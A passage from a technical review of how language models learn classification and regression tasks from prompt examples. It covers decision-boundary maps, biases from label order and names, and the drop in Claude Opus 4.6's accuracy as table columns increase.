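| Map | Accuracy | Smoothness |
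| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct horizontal boundary | 100% | 1.00 |
| Straight boundary, tilted by 11 degrees | 95% | 0.996 |
| Correct boundary plus 500 isolated errors | 95% | 0.95 |
| Correct diagonal boundary | 100% | 0.98 |

The last row shows a small flaw in the measure. A diagonal line on a grid is a staircase, so even a perfect diagonal boundary doesn't score 1.

The method is practical only for very few features, because a grid with G points along each of d dimensions needs G^d queries. With 50 points per dimension, that is 2,500 queries in two dimensions but about 10²⁷ in 16. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) makes the related criticism that earlier work on language models' decision boundaries covers only specially designed toy tasks, not general text generation.

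### Fragmented regions

Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, mapped the decisions of models ranging from a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o on a 50 by 50 grid covering the range of the exemplars. They used three kinds of classification task from the scikit-learn library. In the linear task, a straight line separates the two classes. In the circle task, one class forms a small circle inside a larger circle formed by the other. In the moon task, the classes form two interlocking half circles. Each input was a pair of numbers written as text, and the labels were usually Foo and Bar.

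With 128 exemplars of a linear task, every model's map, including GPT-4o's, had a ragged boundary and fragmented regions. Larger models tended to be more accurate, but their maps were not clearly smoother. As the number of exemplars rose from 8 to 256, Llama 2 7B's map remained fragmented, although accuracy tended to improve. The accuracy of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B grew about as fast as that of two standard methods, a support vector machine and a small neural network.

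A model can have both high accuracy and a fragmented map, partly because the two cover different inputs. Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy on 100 new points from the same distribution as the exemplars. The map covers the whole rectangle evenly, including corners where the task generator rarely places a point. Errors in those corners are easy to see on the map but have little effect on accuracy.

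The standard classifiers that Zhao and colleagues mapped for comparison were also bound to produce tidy maps. Their decision tree had at most three levels, so it could divide the square into at most eight rectangles. Their nearest-neighbour method took a vote among the five nearest examples, which removes many of the small isolated regions that a single neighbour would produce. The maps of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 may contain some random speckle because the researchers used the word each model generated instead of comparing the probabilities of the two labels. If the model picked that word with any randomness, its answers would vary wherever the two labels had similar probabilities.

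### Label names, order and precision

Swapping the label names Foo and Bar changed the class that Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B predicted for some inputs. A learner with no preference between the names would produce the same decision regions after the swap, so even semantically unrelated labels influenced the models' predictions.

The order of the exemplars also mattered. Zhao and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B the same 32 exemplars in five orders and got five different maps. This rules out an exact match with methods that ignore order, such as least squares or nearest neighbour, but not an approximate one. Shen and colleagues' results from reordering prompts for LLaMA-7B support the same conclusion.

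The third influence was numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each of the model's weights. Using 4 bits instead of 8 saves memory but rounds the weights more coarsely. For Llama 2 7B, this changed the answers mainly where the model had given the two classes nearly equal probability. Some regions around exemplars switched from the exemplars' class to the other class. All the open models' maps used 8-bit weights, so rounding may have made them somewhat more ragged too.

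These effects suggest that part of the fragmentation is noise around an underlying boundary. Averaging the label probabilities over many orders of the examples and both assignments of the label names would test this. Islands caused by a particular order would fade from the averaged map, while those caused by the way the model learns would remain.

### Training a model to draw smoother boundaries

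One way to fine-tune a model, which means updating its weights by further training, is to train it on the exemplars themselves. When Zhao and colleagues did this with 128 exemplars, the decision boundary remained ragged.

A second method is to train the model on many other classification tasks. The researchers generated 1,000 linear, circle and moon tasks in equal proportions, with 256 points each. The model received between 8 and 128 labeled points and learned to predict the labels of the rest. The test tasks came from the same three families but had different settings, and their classes were usually harder to separate. The fine-tuned models produced much smoother boundaries on these test tasks.

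After training only on two-class linear tasks, Llama 3 8B also drew smoother boundaries on circle and moon tasks and on tasks with three or four classes. The training probably improved something that all these tasks share, such as how the model processes pairs of numbers or compares a query with the examples, because a model that had only learned to draw straight lines should have done badly on circles.

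Training the attention layers or the layer that turns text into vectors made the boundary smoother, while training only the final output layer helped less. In another version, the researchers froze the transformer and attached new input and output layers. A new input layer, which took the numbers directly instead of as text, again helped more than a new output layer. Some of the raggedness therefore probably comes from the way a language model represents numbers, before it applies any learning rule to them.

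Transformers with 0.1 to 9.7 million parameters, trained from scratch on such tasks, also produced smooth boundaries, and the smaller ones generalised better. So neither the transformer architecture nor small model size explains the fragmented maps.

Choosing better examples for the prompt can improve a model's decisions without any training. Zhao and colleagues repeatedly found the grid points where the model's probabilities were closest to 50%, labelled some of them with an accurate classifier and added them to the prompt. This gave smoother boundaries and higher accuracy than adding the same number of random points. The model's uncertainty evidently helped locate the boundary, even when its map was irregular.

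### Boundaries at different angles

Zhao and colleagues judged their maps by eye, and one can infer little about what a model is doing from the maps' raggedness alone. Confavreux and colleagues looked for systematic patterns in the maps by varying the hidden classifier in a controlled way.

Their inputs are pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, written (n1, n2), and the labels are Baz and Rud. They chose these names because most open models read each one as a single token and because the names are rarer in training text than Foo and Bar. A straight line at an angle θ to the n1 axis separates the classes. At 0 degrees the label depends only on n2, at 90 degrees only on n1, and at 45 degrees on which number is larger.

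Confavreux and colleagues mainly tested Llama 3 8B. They gave it equal numbers of examples from each class, up to 200 per class, and measured its accuracy on all 10,000 possible inputs. They also fine-tuned the model on the same examples in the same order, restarting from the original weights for each number of examples. The model learned at similar speeds and reached similar accuracy with prompting and fine-tuning. With both methods it reproduced the labels of the examples almost perfectly, though fine-tuning made it more confident.

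The maps showed two biases under prompting, most clearly with few exemplars. The model tended to reuse an exemplar's label for inputs that shared one of its numbers. If the prompt labelled (30, 70) as Baz, the model tended to answer Baz for other inputs with 30 as their first number or 70 as their second, which created vertical and horizontal stripes on the map. It also tended to compare the two numbers, which pulled the boundary towards the diagonal. Traces of both biases remained with 200 exemplars per class.

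The angle of the boundary determines how useful each bias is. The table gives the expected accuracy of three simple rules, assuming the boundary passes through the centre of the grid. The first two rules copy the label of a random exemplar that shares one number with the query. The third rule uses only which number is larger, assuming it is already known which label corresponds to each answer.

| Angle of the boundary | Copy from an exemplar with the same n1 | Copy from an exemplar with the same n2 | Compare n1 with n2 |
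| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| 30° | 56% | 81% | 89% |
| 45° | 67% | 67% | 100% |
| 60° | 81% | 56% | 89% |
| 90° | 100% | 50% | 75% |

A model with the first bias should therefore do best at 0 and 90 degrees, and one with the second should do best at 45. Confavreux and colleagues tested each angle with 20 random sets of exemplars and found both advantages. Neither rule alone explains this, because comparing the numbers would make 0 and 90 degrees the hardest angles, while copying would give 45 degrees no advantage.

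The researchers also fitted a straight line to each map and measured its angle. The fitted angle was too large when the true angle was 30 degrees and too small when it was 60, so the model's boundary shifted towards the diagonal in both cases. Fine-tuned models also did better at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, but their boundaries shifted less.

Accuracy at a single angle would have hidden this inductive bias. At 30 degrees, a model could score 89% just by comparing the two numbers, without learning anything about the slope of the line. A boundary at 135 degrees controls for this shortcut, because the label then depends on the sum of the numbers, and knowing which is larger does not help predict it.

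Copying seen values also becomes more useful as the prompt grows. About a third of all inputs share a number with an exemplar in the same position when there are 10 exemplars per class, and nearly all do when there are 200. With 200, a model that had found the relevant feature could look up almost every answer at 0 or 90 degrees without knowing that the numbers have an order. High accuracy at these angles is therefore weaker evidence that the model uses a numerical rule than the same accuracy at 30 or 60 degrees.

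### When the labels alternate

In most of these experiments, the examples were in random order. Confavreux and colleagues also tried prompts that alternated between the two classes, starting with class 1 and ending with class 2. Llama 3 8B then assigned every query to class 1, even inputs that the prompt had labelled as class 2. The result was the same for all 10 random sets of examples.

For such a prompt, the model found a pattern in the order of the labels that fitted every example. The linear rule also fitted every example, but the two rules disagreed about half of the queries, so accuracy was 50%. The map is a single block of colour. A model that had learned nothing could produce the same map and accuracy. The film and restaurant reviews in the experiment by Si and colleagues were ambiguous in a similar way, except that here one of the competing rules concerns the order of the labels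 rather than the inputs.

More complicated repeating orders, with cycles of four, six or eight labels (such as 12121221), reduced accuracy much less, and the longer ones had little or no detectable effect. The model seems to be sensitive only to patterns it can detect from the last few labels.

Confavreux and colleagues conclude that the model can choose among several algorithms, including pattern matching, number comparison and linear classification. Bai and colleagues had already proved that this is possible for transformers in general. But the experiment's results can be explained without a separate step that makes the choice. When the labels in a prompt alternate, Baz always follows Rud, so a circuit that counts which label follows which would strongly favour Baz after Rud. If the model adds this signal to the evidence from the inputs, the stronger of the two will determine the answer.

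*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* also alternates the labels in its published procedure for random linear classifiers, which would have reduced the accuracy of a model like Llama 3 8B to chance. The largest Codex model did better than chance, so either it was less sensitive to the pattern or the actual prompts were in a different order.

Randomly shuffling the examples was less damaging. Confavreux and colleagues report that the behaviour of Llama 3 8B was robust to shuffling, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that the model's decision map changed with each order. Both findings can be true, because the details of a boundary can move while its overall accuracy and biases stay the same.

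### Other models, adjectives and a non-linear rule

Both biases, the stripes and the pull towards the diagonal, also appeared in Qwen3-8B, Gemma3-12B and Gemma3-27B, particularly with few exemplars. Confavreux and colleagues gave the models the same sequence of exemplars, with a boundary at 30 degrees. Several newer and larger models were less accurate than Llama 3 8B and needed more exemplars. The comparison used only one sequence, so it is better evidence that the biases are common than that any model is a worse learner.

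In another version of the task, adjectives ranging from "Abysmal" to "Amazing" replaced the numbers. Llama 3 8B still improved with more exemplars, but much more slowly, and both biases were weaker. The model could evidently use the order of the adjectives, which the prompt never stated and which it must have learned in training. The adjective task therefore depends more on stored knowledge than the numerical one does.

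A third version combined two straight boundaries at right angles, dividing the square into four parts, with opposite parts sharing a label. Learning was again slower, and the angle made less difference. No single comparison or feature value determines the label in this task, so the model's usual shortcuts help less.

### Internal differences between prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting and fine-tuning produced similar accuracy in Llama 3 8B, but very different activations. To compare them, Confavreux and colleagues recorded the activations at the last position of the query for all 10,000 inputs, after every layer. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the activation vectors u and v for each pair of inputs:

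cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

This equals 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

In the early layers, the two methods gave similar results. By the middle layers of the fine-tuned model, the activations had collapsed into two groups pointing in opposite directions, one for each class, and the differences between inputs with the same label had largely disappeared. Under prompting, the activations kept much more information about individual inputs throughout the network.

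The collapse also occurred when the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B. Training a small set of additional weights with LoRA reduced the collapse, but the activations still looked more like those from full fine-tuning than those from prompting. Freezing the final output layer did not prevent the collapse. It appeared as the model learned the task and kept growing after accuracy stopped improving.

Prompting had a distinctive effect on the model's activations. Inputs that appeared as exemplars in the prompt had activations more similar to one another than to those of new inputs of their own class, even when their labels differed. The activations therefore contained a signal for whether an input had already appeared in the prompt, which would be useful for looking up its label. This fits the model's nearly perfect accuracy on repeated exemplars and its bias towards values already seen. It doesn't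 prove that the model uses the signal, because the researchers did not alter the activations to see whether the answers changed.

These results are compatible with those of Xiong and colleagues, who found that a model's activations for the two classes became easier to separate as the prompt included more examples. Two groups of activations can move apart even if the activations within each group remain distinct from one another.

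Confavreux and colleagues take the differences as evidence that prompting relies on assumptions from training and does not carry out literal gradient descent. The biases support the first claim well. The second has the same problem as the comparison by Shen and colleagues, because a difference between prompting and fine-tuning doesn't rule out gradient descent on a small model inside the transformer's calculations.

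### Does a ragged boundary count against learning?

A ragged decision boundary doesn't show that a model isn't learning, though Zhao and colleagues treat fragmented maps as a sign that the models generalise poorly despite their high accuracy. Nearest neighbour is a learning algorithm, and its boundary is also ragged, made of short straight pieces that each lie midway between two exemplars with different labels. As the number of exemplars grows without limit, its error rate falls, under mild conditions, to at most twice the lowest rate that any method could achieve. If a clean boundary separates the classes, that lowest rate is zero, so nearest neighbour's error rate approaches zero.

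Fine-tuning is an even clearer example. It is gradient descent by definition, and with 128 exemplars it left Zhao and colleagues' maps ragged.

A ragged map is evidence against the model running logistic regression accurately on the two numbers, because logistic regression can only draw a straight line and would never produce islands. The error of a learner without that restriction falls more slowly as examples are added. In two dimensions, with noiseless labels, nearest neighbour needs about four times as many examples to halve its error, because the gaps between neighbouring examples have to shrink by half, while a good linear method needs only about twice as many. A ragged map on a linear task therefore means that the model isn't taking full advantage of the rule's simplicity, even if its accuracy is rising.

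The shape of the fragments can show whether a nearest-neighbour rule produced them. Under that rule, every region of the map contains at least one exemplar with the region's label, and the area immediately around an exemplar always has that exemplar's label. An isolated region labelled Foo that contains no Foo exemplar must have another cause. The map from the 4-bit version of Llama 2 7B did not fit the rule, because the model gave the wrong label to areas around some exemplars.

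Even this test applies only to distances on the plotted grid. A language model compares activations, and those for 39 and 40 may be further apart than those for 30 and 40. A simple rule applied to the activations, such as choosing the class with the nearer average, could then produce a ragged boundary when plotted against the original numbers. This would explain why retraining the input layer made boundaries smoother. It also means that researchers can't identify an algorithm from a map without some knowledge of how the model represents its inputs.

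More recently, Garnelo and Czarnecki found that the maps of Claude Opus 4.6 agree closely with those of nearest neighbour and a Gaussian process, which gives some support to a distance-based account in two dimensions. The agreement with nearest neighbours in *The Alchemy of Thought* is less informative. That study selected the exemplars most similar to each query and let all of them vote, so its nearest-neighbour method always chose the most common label in the prompt. A language model could agree with it just by favouring that label.

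Language models don't always generalise by overall similarity. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) devised a test to distinguish generalising by similarity from generalising by a simple rule. Suppose a prompt labels red circles and red squares Foo and blue squares Bar, and the query is a blue circle. Colour alone explains all the labels, so a learner that looks for a simple rule answers Bar. A learner that compares whole examples has no clear answer, because a blue circle shares one feature with the red circle and one with the blue square.

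Small transformers trained to learn from examples split their answers evenly, as overall similarity predicts, unless their training tasks required a rule. A language model with 1 billion parameters also behaved as if it used only similarity. One with 7 billion leaned somewhat towards the rule, and one with 70 billion leaned further. Chan and colleagues suggest that simple rules help predict text and that larger models learn this better. On a map, a rule based on one feature appears as a vertical or horizontal boundary, and Llama 3 8B also did well on such boundaries.

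## Why accuracy falls as the number of features grows

Decision maps are practical only for about two features, but ordinary tables often have dozens. To find out what limits a language model on wider tables, Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) whole tables, each in a single message with three text files: the features of the labelled rows, their labels, and the features of the rows to classify. The model had no tools and answered in one reply.

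The researchers started with 19 small datasets and excluded those that the model appeared to have memorised and those that no baseline could learn. The remaining 11, two of them artificial, had 150 to 690 rows and 4 to 60 features. In each trial, four fifths of the rows served as examples and the rest as queries. Opus 4.6 averaged 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the score for always guessing the most common class and 1 is the score of the best baseline.

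Garnelo and Czarnecki tested five possible causes of this weak result: overlap between the classes, the table format, the precision of the numbers, the number of queries per message and the number of features.

### Overlap, format, precision and batch size

Overlapping classes make any rule harder to find. To vary the overlap, the researchers drew a line between the centres of two classes and moved every point of one class along it, in five steps. The centres coincided at one extreme, and a boundary perpendicular to the line separated the classes completely at the other.

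All methods improved as the classes moved apart, but Opus 4.6 improved least. Its score rose by 0.09 per step, compared with 0.37 for logistic regression. At full separation, it was only about 40% of the way from majority guessing to full accuracy, while all baselines succeeded. Overlap between the classes therefore explains some of the errors but not most of them. Separated classes could still be hard for a model that struggles with many features, because the gap between them may appear only when several columns are combined.

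The table format was a plausible cause of the drop in accuracy because CSV text runs row by row, which puts the values of one column far apart. To test this, Garnelo and Czarnecki added the correct answer to the table as an extra feature, for both exemplars and queries. The model had to find the column that always matched the labels and copy it. It did this almost perfectly at most table widths, even with 60 columns. This rules out only a basic failure to read the table, because copying one column is much easier than combining 30.

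Other evidence on format is mixed. *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model* (Ding, 2026) pooled tests that 126 students ran on two small GPT-4.1 models and 18 tables. Writing the rows as sentences instead of name-value pairs changed the error by a median of only 0.003. But Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025) found that renaming the variables could change the size of a language model's prediction error by as much as 82%. Names can't explain the results for Opus 4.6, because the columns it was given had only numbers as headings.

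Garnelo and Czarnecki rounded every feature to one, four or eight decimal places, and the score hardly changed, so long strings of digits were not the problem. Rounding doesn't show whether reading numbers as text is a handicap, because the model still reads the rounded numbers as text. Zhao and colleagues' models produced smoother decision boundaries when a new input layer took the numbers directly.

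The last of the four failed explanations was that the model had to label too many rows in one reply. The researchers split each set of queries into halves or quarters and sent each part separately, with the same exemplars. The average score was 0.42 for the full set, 0.41 for halves and 0.41 for quarters. Even the quarters contained roughly 7 to 35 rows, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would do with one query at a time. But if too little computation per row were the main problem, labeling a quarter as many rows per reply should have helped at least somewhat.

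### Changing the number of columns

Tables with more features usually differ in other ways too, such as how hard the task is. Garnelo and Czarnecki therefore used random projection, which changes the number of columns in a given table. Each new column is a weighted sum of all d original features, with random weights:

zⱼ = rⱼ₁x₁ + rⱼ₂x₂ + … + rⱼ_d x_d

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma explains why a random projection roughly keeps the information. With suitable random weights and enough new columns, the distances between points keep nearly the same proportions, so points that were close together stay close. If there are as many new columns as old ones, the projection normally loses nothing, because one can solve the equations to recover the original features, but reducing 60 columns to two loses a lot of information.

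A good learner should do at least as well with more projected columns as with fewer. The researchers tried 1, 2, 4 and so on up to the table's original number of columns, with new random weights each time. All eight baselines' scores stayed flat or rose. Only Opus 4.6 got worse, losing 0.009 per added column on average, or about 0.27 over 30 columns. With about 16 or more columns, it did no better on most of the datasets than always guessing the most common class. The correlation between its score and the number of columns was only −0.21, so the results also varied a great deal for other reasons.

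Projection may have exaggerated the decline because it mixes the features, so a rule that depended on one column now depends on many. In one artificial dataset, for example, the label is defined as the parity of 31 comparisons involving 32 features, but it is always 1 when the last feature is above 0.5 and always 0 when that feature is below −0.5. A single cut on that feature therefore predicts the label correctly about 75% of the time. After projection, no single column contains this rule.

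The scores on the original tables also suggest that mixing did some harm. Six of the 11 tables have more than 16 features. If Opus 4.6 had scored zero on all six, it would have needed an average of 0.93 on the other five to reach its overall score, nearly matching the best baselines on each of those five.

To deal with this problem, Garnelo and Czarnecki ran a second experiment. They took 20 artificial tasks with two features and expanded each one to 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 columns, where each column is a randomly weighted sum of the two features. For example, weights of (1, 2), (2, −1) and (−1, 1) turn the point (3, 5) into the values 13, 1 and 2. Only one point gives both 13 and 1, so the third value is redundant. With 64 columns, a learner could ignore 62 of them without losing any information.

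The accuracy of Opus 4.6 fell rapidly as the number of columns grew, while every baseline stayed level or improved. All the versions with 4 to 64 columns are mixed, so mixing can't explain the decline across them. In an ordinary 16-dimensional task, such as the one on which Codex scored 19 points above guessing, any learner needs more exemplars because it has more weights to estimate. Here the hidden rule stays two-dimensional, so a need for more exemplars can't explain the decline either. With enough exemplars to determine the fit, least squares would make exactly the same predictions from 64 columns as from two, so Opus 4.6 can't have been running it accurately on the columns.

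More columns also make the prompt longer, which could reduce accuracy by itself. Length is probably not the main cause, because in the earlier results the model copied an answer column from a wide table without losing accuracy, and shortening the prompt by rounding the numbers didn't help. Repeating the same two columns 32 times would be a more direct control, since it lengthens the prompt without adding new features to combine.

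### A search for a matching algorithm

Garnelo and Czarnecki also tried to identify the model's method by comparing its predictions with those of 252 versions of standard classifiers. They began with the 20 two-dimensional tasks. Opus 4.6 received 60 labelled points and classified a grid of 400 others. The researchers repeated this ten times with the grid points in different orders and took the majority answer for each point.

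The closest match was a Gaussian process with a kernel for moderately rough functions, which gave the same answer on 91.6% of grid points. Nearest neighbour agreed on 91.0%. Distance-based methods were also the best matches for Qwen3-235B, an open model that the researchers tested only on these tasks. This shared pattern is more informative than the exact ranking, because two accurate classifiers will agree on most points whatever their methods.

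On the 11 benchmark tables, most of which have many more features, no classifier closely matched Opus 4.6's predictions. The best agreed with 64.8% of them, and the top 30 all agreed with between 64.0% and 64.8%, though they included methods as different as shallow random forests and very smooth Gaussian processes. Chance would produce nearly as much agreement. On a two-class task, a model that is right 64% of the time and a classifier that is right 85% of the time would agree on 60% of rows if their errors were unrelated.

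The model might still use a standard method that gives way to guessing as columns are added. To test this, the researchers replaced some of each classifier's predictions with the most common class. The probability of replacement depended on the number of features d:

P(replace) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ad + b)))

They chose a and b separately for each classifier to maximise its agreement with Opus 4.6. Among the 30 best matches, agreement rose by 0.38 percentage points on average and 0.64 at most.

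This is good evidence against models gradually shifting towards predicting the most common class, but not against random guessing. If a model followed some classifier on 30% of rows in a two-class task and guessed at random on the rest, it would agree with that classifier on 65% of rows, close to the best figure in the study. Adding noise to the classifier couldn't raise the agreement, because the guesses are unpredictable. Running each wide table several times would help detect random guessing, since the guesses would change between runs. The two-dimensional comparison did use repeated runs, and its majority votes removed much of the randomness, which accounts for some of the difference between 91.6% and 64.8%.

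If the model relies on distance, it could struggle with wide tables because it has trouble finding the rows close to the query. In *Beyond the Vote*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026) used a program to find them instead. For each query in 19 datasets, the program put only the eight closest labelled rows in the prompt. The study then compared four open language models with a vote among the same eight rows that gave closer rows more weight.

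The vote was right 85.5% of the time, and the best language model, Gemma3-27B, was right 85.3% of the time. The other three models scored 1.9 to 3.5 points below the vote. A model can get much of this accuracy without reading the features, by naming the most common label in the prompt. But when that label covered only four of the eight rows, Gemma3-27B beat the vote by 3.6 points, so it was using some information from the features. The results fit the idea that searching the whole table is the difficult step, though Wang and colleagues did not test this by varying the number of columns.

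### The rules the model states

In a separate experiment on the 20 two-dimensional tasks, Garnelo and Czarnecki gave 160 labelled points to Opus 4.6 and asked it to label 40 new points, explain its rule, and write the rule as a line of code. They used the code to draw the rule's boundary, then judged by eye whether it had the right shape.

| Predictions match the data | Stated rule matches the data | Tasks |
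| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Yes | No | 4 |
| No | No | 10 |

The model therefore stated the wrong rule in 14 of the 20 tasks. In the four tasks in the middle row, it predicted well but described a boundary that would have predicted badly. Its labels in those tasks must have come from a calculation other than the one it described, as Claude 3 Opus's accurate answers did in the earlier regression trials.

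A model can have a consistent method and still produce a mismatch of this kind. Nearest neighbour can follow a spiral boundary accurately, but its rule consists of all the stored points and doesn't fit in a short line of code. A model that works by similarity would have to invent a simpler rule to satisfy the request. Having only two features doesn't guarantee success either, since the ten tasks in the last row include spirals and checkerboards, which are hard to learn from so few points.

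### How much reasoning the test allowed

Many language models can write out a long chain of reasoning, often called thinking, before they answer. Garnelo and Czarnecki give a limit of 16,000 output tokens and 60 seconds per request but don't state a thinking setting, which was probably off. According to *Adaptive thinking*, AWS's guide to using Claude models through Amazon's cloud service, the related model Sonnet 4.6 ran without thinking unless the request enabled it, and thinking became the default only with Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

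The model could still reason in its visible reply. The prompt's instructions were to analyse the relationship between features and labels, then predict, with the predictions on the last line. The limits rarely cut this reasoning short, since the main run needed only 496 attempts to get 475 successful replies. The results therefore reflect more than instant answers, though the model could probably do better with thinking switched on.

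Even so, 16,000 tokens are far too few to write out the arithmetic for fitting a standard classifier. With 120 exemplars and 32 features, one gradient step for logistic regression takes 7,680 multiplications: 3,840 for the weighted sums and 3,840 for the gradient. At five tokens each, they would take 38,400 tokens, and fitting requires many steps. Within the limit, the model could write out a search for a simple rule on a few columns, but it had to do any calculation that used the whole table mostly internally.

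More reasoning can help a lot on other tasks that combine scattered information. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), models had to count particular items in a long text, and turning on thinking raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points. Accuracy still fell when the text was long and the count was large. Classifying a row by explicit calculation would also take many small steps, so errors could build up in the same way.

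Evidence from prediction tasks is more mixed. *LLM Flow Processes for Text-Conditioned Regression* (2026) tests a language model on a function that changes abruptly from one straight line to another. The model continued the wrong line without thinking but found the change with thinking. On a San Diego dataset, however, thinking made all the model's sampled forecasts follow the same repeating pattern, which understated the uncertainty.

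In theory, reasoning could also extend in-context learning. If each attention layer improves an estimate by one step, as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the number of layers limits the number of steps. Written reasoning removes that limit, because the model can read its last estimate and improve it again. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) analyses this for linear regression with simple attention models. In this setting, more exemplars make the error shrink faster with each step. Whether the process stays stable and how many steps are best depend on how varied the training tasks were. Longer reasoning could therefore help or harm a model on wide tables, and the theory doesn't predict which for a model trained on text.

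### When the model can run code

Opus 4.6 can write a program that loads a table, fits a logistic regression with scikit-learn and prints the predictions. Scikit-learn includes all eight of Garnelo and Czarnecki's baselines. With a tool for running code, the model could therefore try several of them and should score close to 1 on the study's scale, however many columns the table has. We would learn almost nothing about in-context learning from that score, because scikit-learn would fit the classifiers.

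| What the model may do | Where the fitting takes place | What high accuracy shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer at once | In its activations | It can learn the function in its own calculations |
| Reason in text first | In its activations and its own notes | It can work out a rule step by step |
| Run code | In an external program | It can choose and use a suitable method |
| Train on the task first | In its weights | The network can represent the rule |

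Using code well takes skill. In *TopBench*, Ji, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave models a table of past patients and asked questions such as what another patient's medical bill was likely to be. Models with code tools often searched the table for an existing answer instead of fitting a predictor. *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) describes a more advanced use, in which agents write new components for tabular models and a conventional search finds the best combination for each dataset. The gains were consistent, but they reflect the agents' knowledge of programming and machine learning.

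Many evaluations of recent models provide a code tool from the start. *SleuthBench* (2026) tests six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on finding hidden patterns in tables of 1,000 rows. It gives them Python instead of putting the table in the prompt, citing 2024 research in which language models were unreliable even at looking up cells. The copying test with Opus 4.6 suggests that this reason is partly out of date. Providing Python is still sensible for practical work, but it means the benchmark can't show whether newer models handle wide tables better without running code.

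### How far the result reaches

The finding about dimension comes from only one model, since Qwen3-235B was tested only in the two-dimensional comparison. It also comes from small tables, partly because large ones don't fit in a prompt. Garnelo and Czarnecki estimate that a table with 100,000 rows and 20 columns would take about 16 million tokens, far more than the one million that current Claude models accept, and would cost about $80 per attempt.

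Other tests of language models on tables are too scattered to fill the gap. In *Why are LLMs missing on Tabular Benchmark Leaderboards?*, Çelik and Purucker of Prior Labs acknowledge that no one has exhaustive benchmark figures, although many people in the field take it as known that language models do badly. They attribute the lack of figures to the cost, the choice of text format and the risk that models have memorised public datasets. Prior Labs sells a competing product, but Çelik and Purucker also report that language models do well on tables with at most 64 labelled rows, where knowing what the columns mean helps more than fitting the data.

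Ding's results fit this description. Five exemplars reduced the error of the small GPT-4.1 models by a median of 0.06, but increasing the number from 1 to 20 usually brought little further gain. A learner estimating a rule from the data should have kept improving. Most of the models' skill on these familiar business tables probably came from stored knowledge, with a few exemplars showing what the task was.

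Newer language models do better on at least one set of wide tables. Dou, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *VRLLM*, tested successive generations of models on 10,000 private payment records from Visa, each with hundreds of features. GPT-6 Astra separated the two classes best, giving an average score of 0.26 to records in the rare class and 0.09 to the others. But no frontier model detected any of the rare class at the low false-alarm rate Visa requires. The prompts contained no examples, so the improvement shows better use of stored knowledge about payments rather than better learning from a table.

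The same study gives strong evidence that a transformer that reads numbers as text can combine hundreds of features when its weights have been adjusted to one task. The study fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model, on billions of these records written as text. At the required false-alarm rate, the model detected 38.3% of the rare class, slightly more than the 37.5% detected by Visa's own specialised model. MachineLearningLM, whose training tasks had up to 50 features, shows that training can also improve learning from examples in the prompt. The decline in Opus 4.6's accuracy is therefore more likely to reflect its training than a fixed limit of the architecture.

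Anyone repeating the projection experiment on newer Claude models would have to decide how to handle thinking. On Opus 5, the original request would run with thinking unless the researcher turned it off. On Opus 5.5, thinking can't be turned off, and requests that try to do so return an error, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. A better score from Opus 5.5 could therefore come from better learning in its internal calculations or from working through the table in text. Varying the amount of thinking along with the number of columns would help to separate these explanations.

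## Comparing language models with an ideal learner

If a model labels 70% of queries correctly, it may be learning poorly, or the exemplars may leave many answers open. Baseline learners help to separate these explanations, but their inductive biases may suit the task badly. A stronger test is possible when the experimenter knows the probability distribution behind the hidden functions. The experimenter can then compute the Bayes-optimal prediction after each exemplar and compare the model's learning curve with the ideal one:

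gap after k exemplars = model's expected loss − ideal learner's expected loss

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) calls this difference the Bayes gap. The gap can't be negative, and it is zero when the model predicts as well as the ideal learner, whatever calculation the model uses. With no exemplars, the gap depends only on the model's prior over functions. Once exemplars are given, it also depends on how well the model uses them.

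The gap between a pretrained language model and an ideal learner is harder to interpret than the gap for a purpose-trained transformer, which could learn what to expect because it trained on the test distribution.

### Functions drawn from a Gaussian process

Akata and colleagues drew functions with one to four features from Gaussian processes, using a kernel that produces very smooth functions and another that produces jagged ones. They used each kernel with a short and a long length scale, which is the distance over which outputs stay correlated. For each function, they computed outputs at 50 random points, with every feature between 0 and 29, and added noise. They gave Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters up to 49 of these input-output pairs and asked for the next output, with no explanation.

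The models beat nearest neighbour, and their error generally approached the Gaussian process's as they were given more exemplars. The two larger models performed similarly, and both did better than the smallest. On functions with short length scales, the models sometimes had lower errors than the Gaussian process. No predictor can beat the ideal one on average, so these lower errors must be due to chance or to a Gaussian process that didn't quite match the functions.

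The nearest-neighbour reference is easy to beat here. According to the paper, the functions' outputs and the noise both have a variance of 0.001. The expected absolute errors of some simple predictors follow from these variances.

| Predictor | Expected error |
| --- | --- |
| Knows the hidden function exactly | 0.025 |
| Always answers zero | 0.036 |
| Nearest neighbour, exemplar at the same point as the query | 0.036 |
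| Nearest neighbour, exemplar too far away to be informative | 0.050 |

Nearest neighbour copies the noise in the nearest example along with the signal, so it never does better than always answering zero. A model could beat this method by averaging the outputs in the prompt, without learning anything about the function's shape. The models' errors fell faster for smoother functions, as the ideal learner's do, which is better evidence of learning than beating nearest neighbour.

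Akata and colleagues also found no noticeable difference in error between functions with few features and functions with four, and call this impressive. However, with four features, a query is typically about 7 units from the nearest of 49 exemplars. Under the paper's smooth kernel, the correlation at that distance is only about 5%, even with the long length scale. Even the ideal learner can therefore do little better than answer zero, and a model can match it without combining four features. So the result doesn't conflict with the drop in Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on wider tables.

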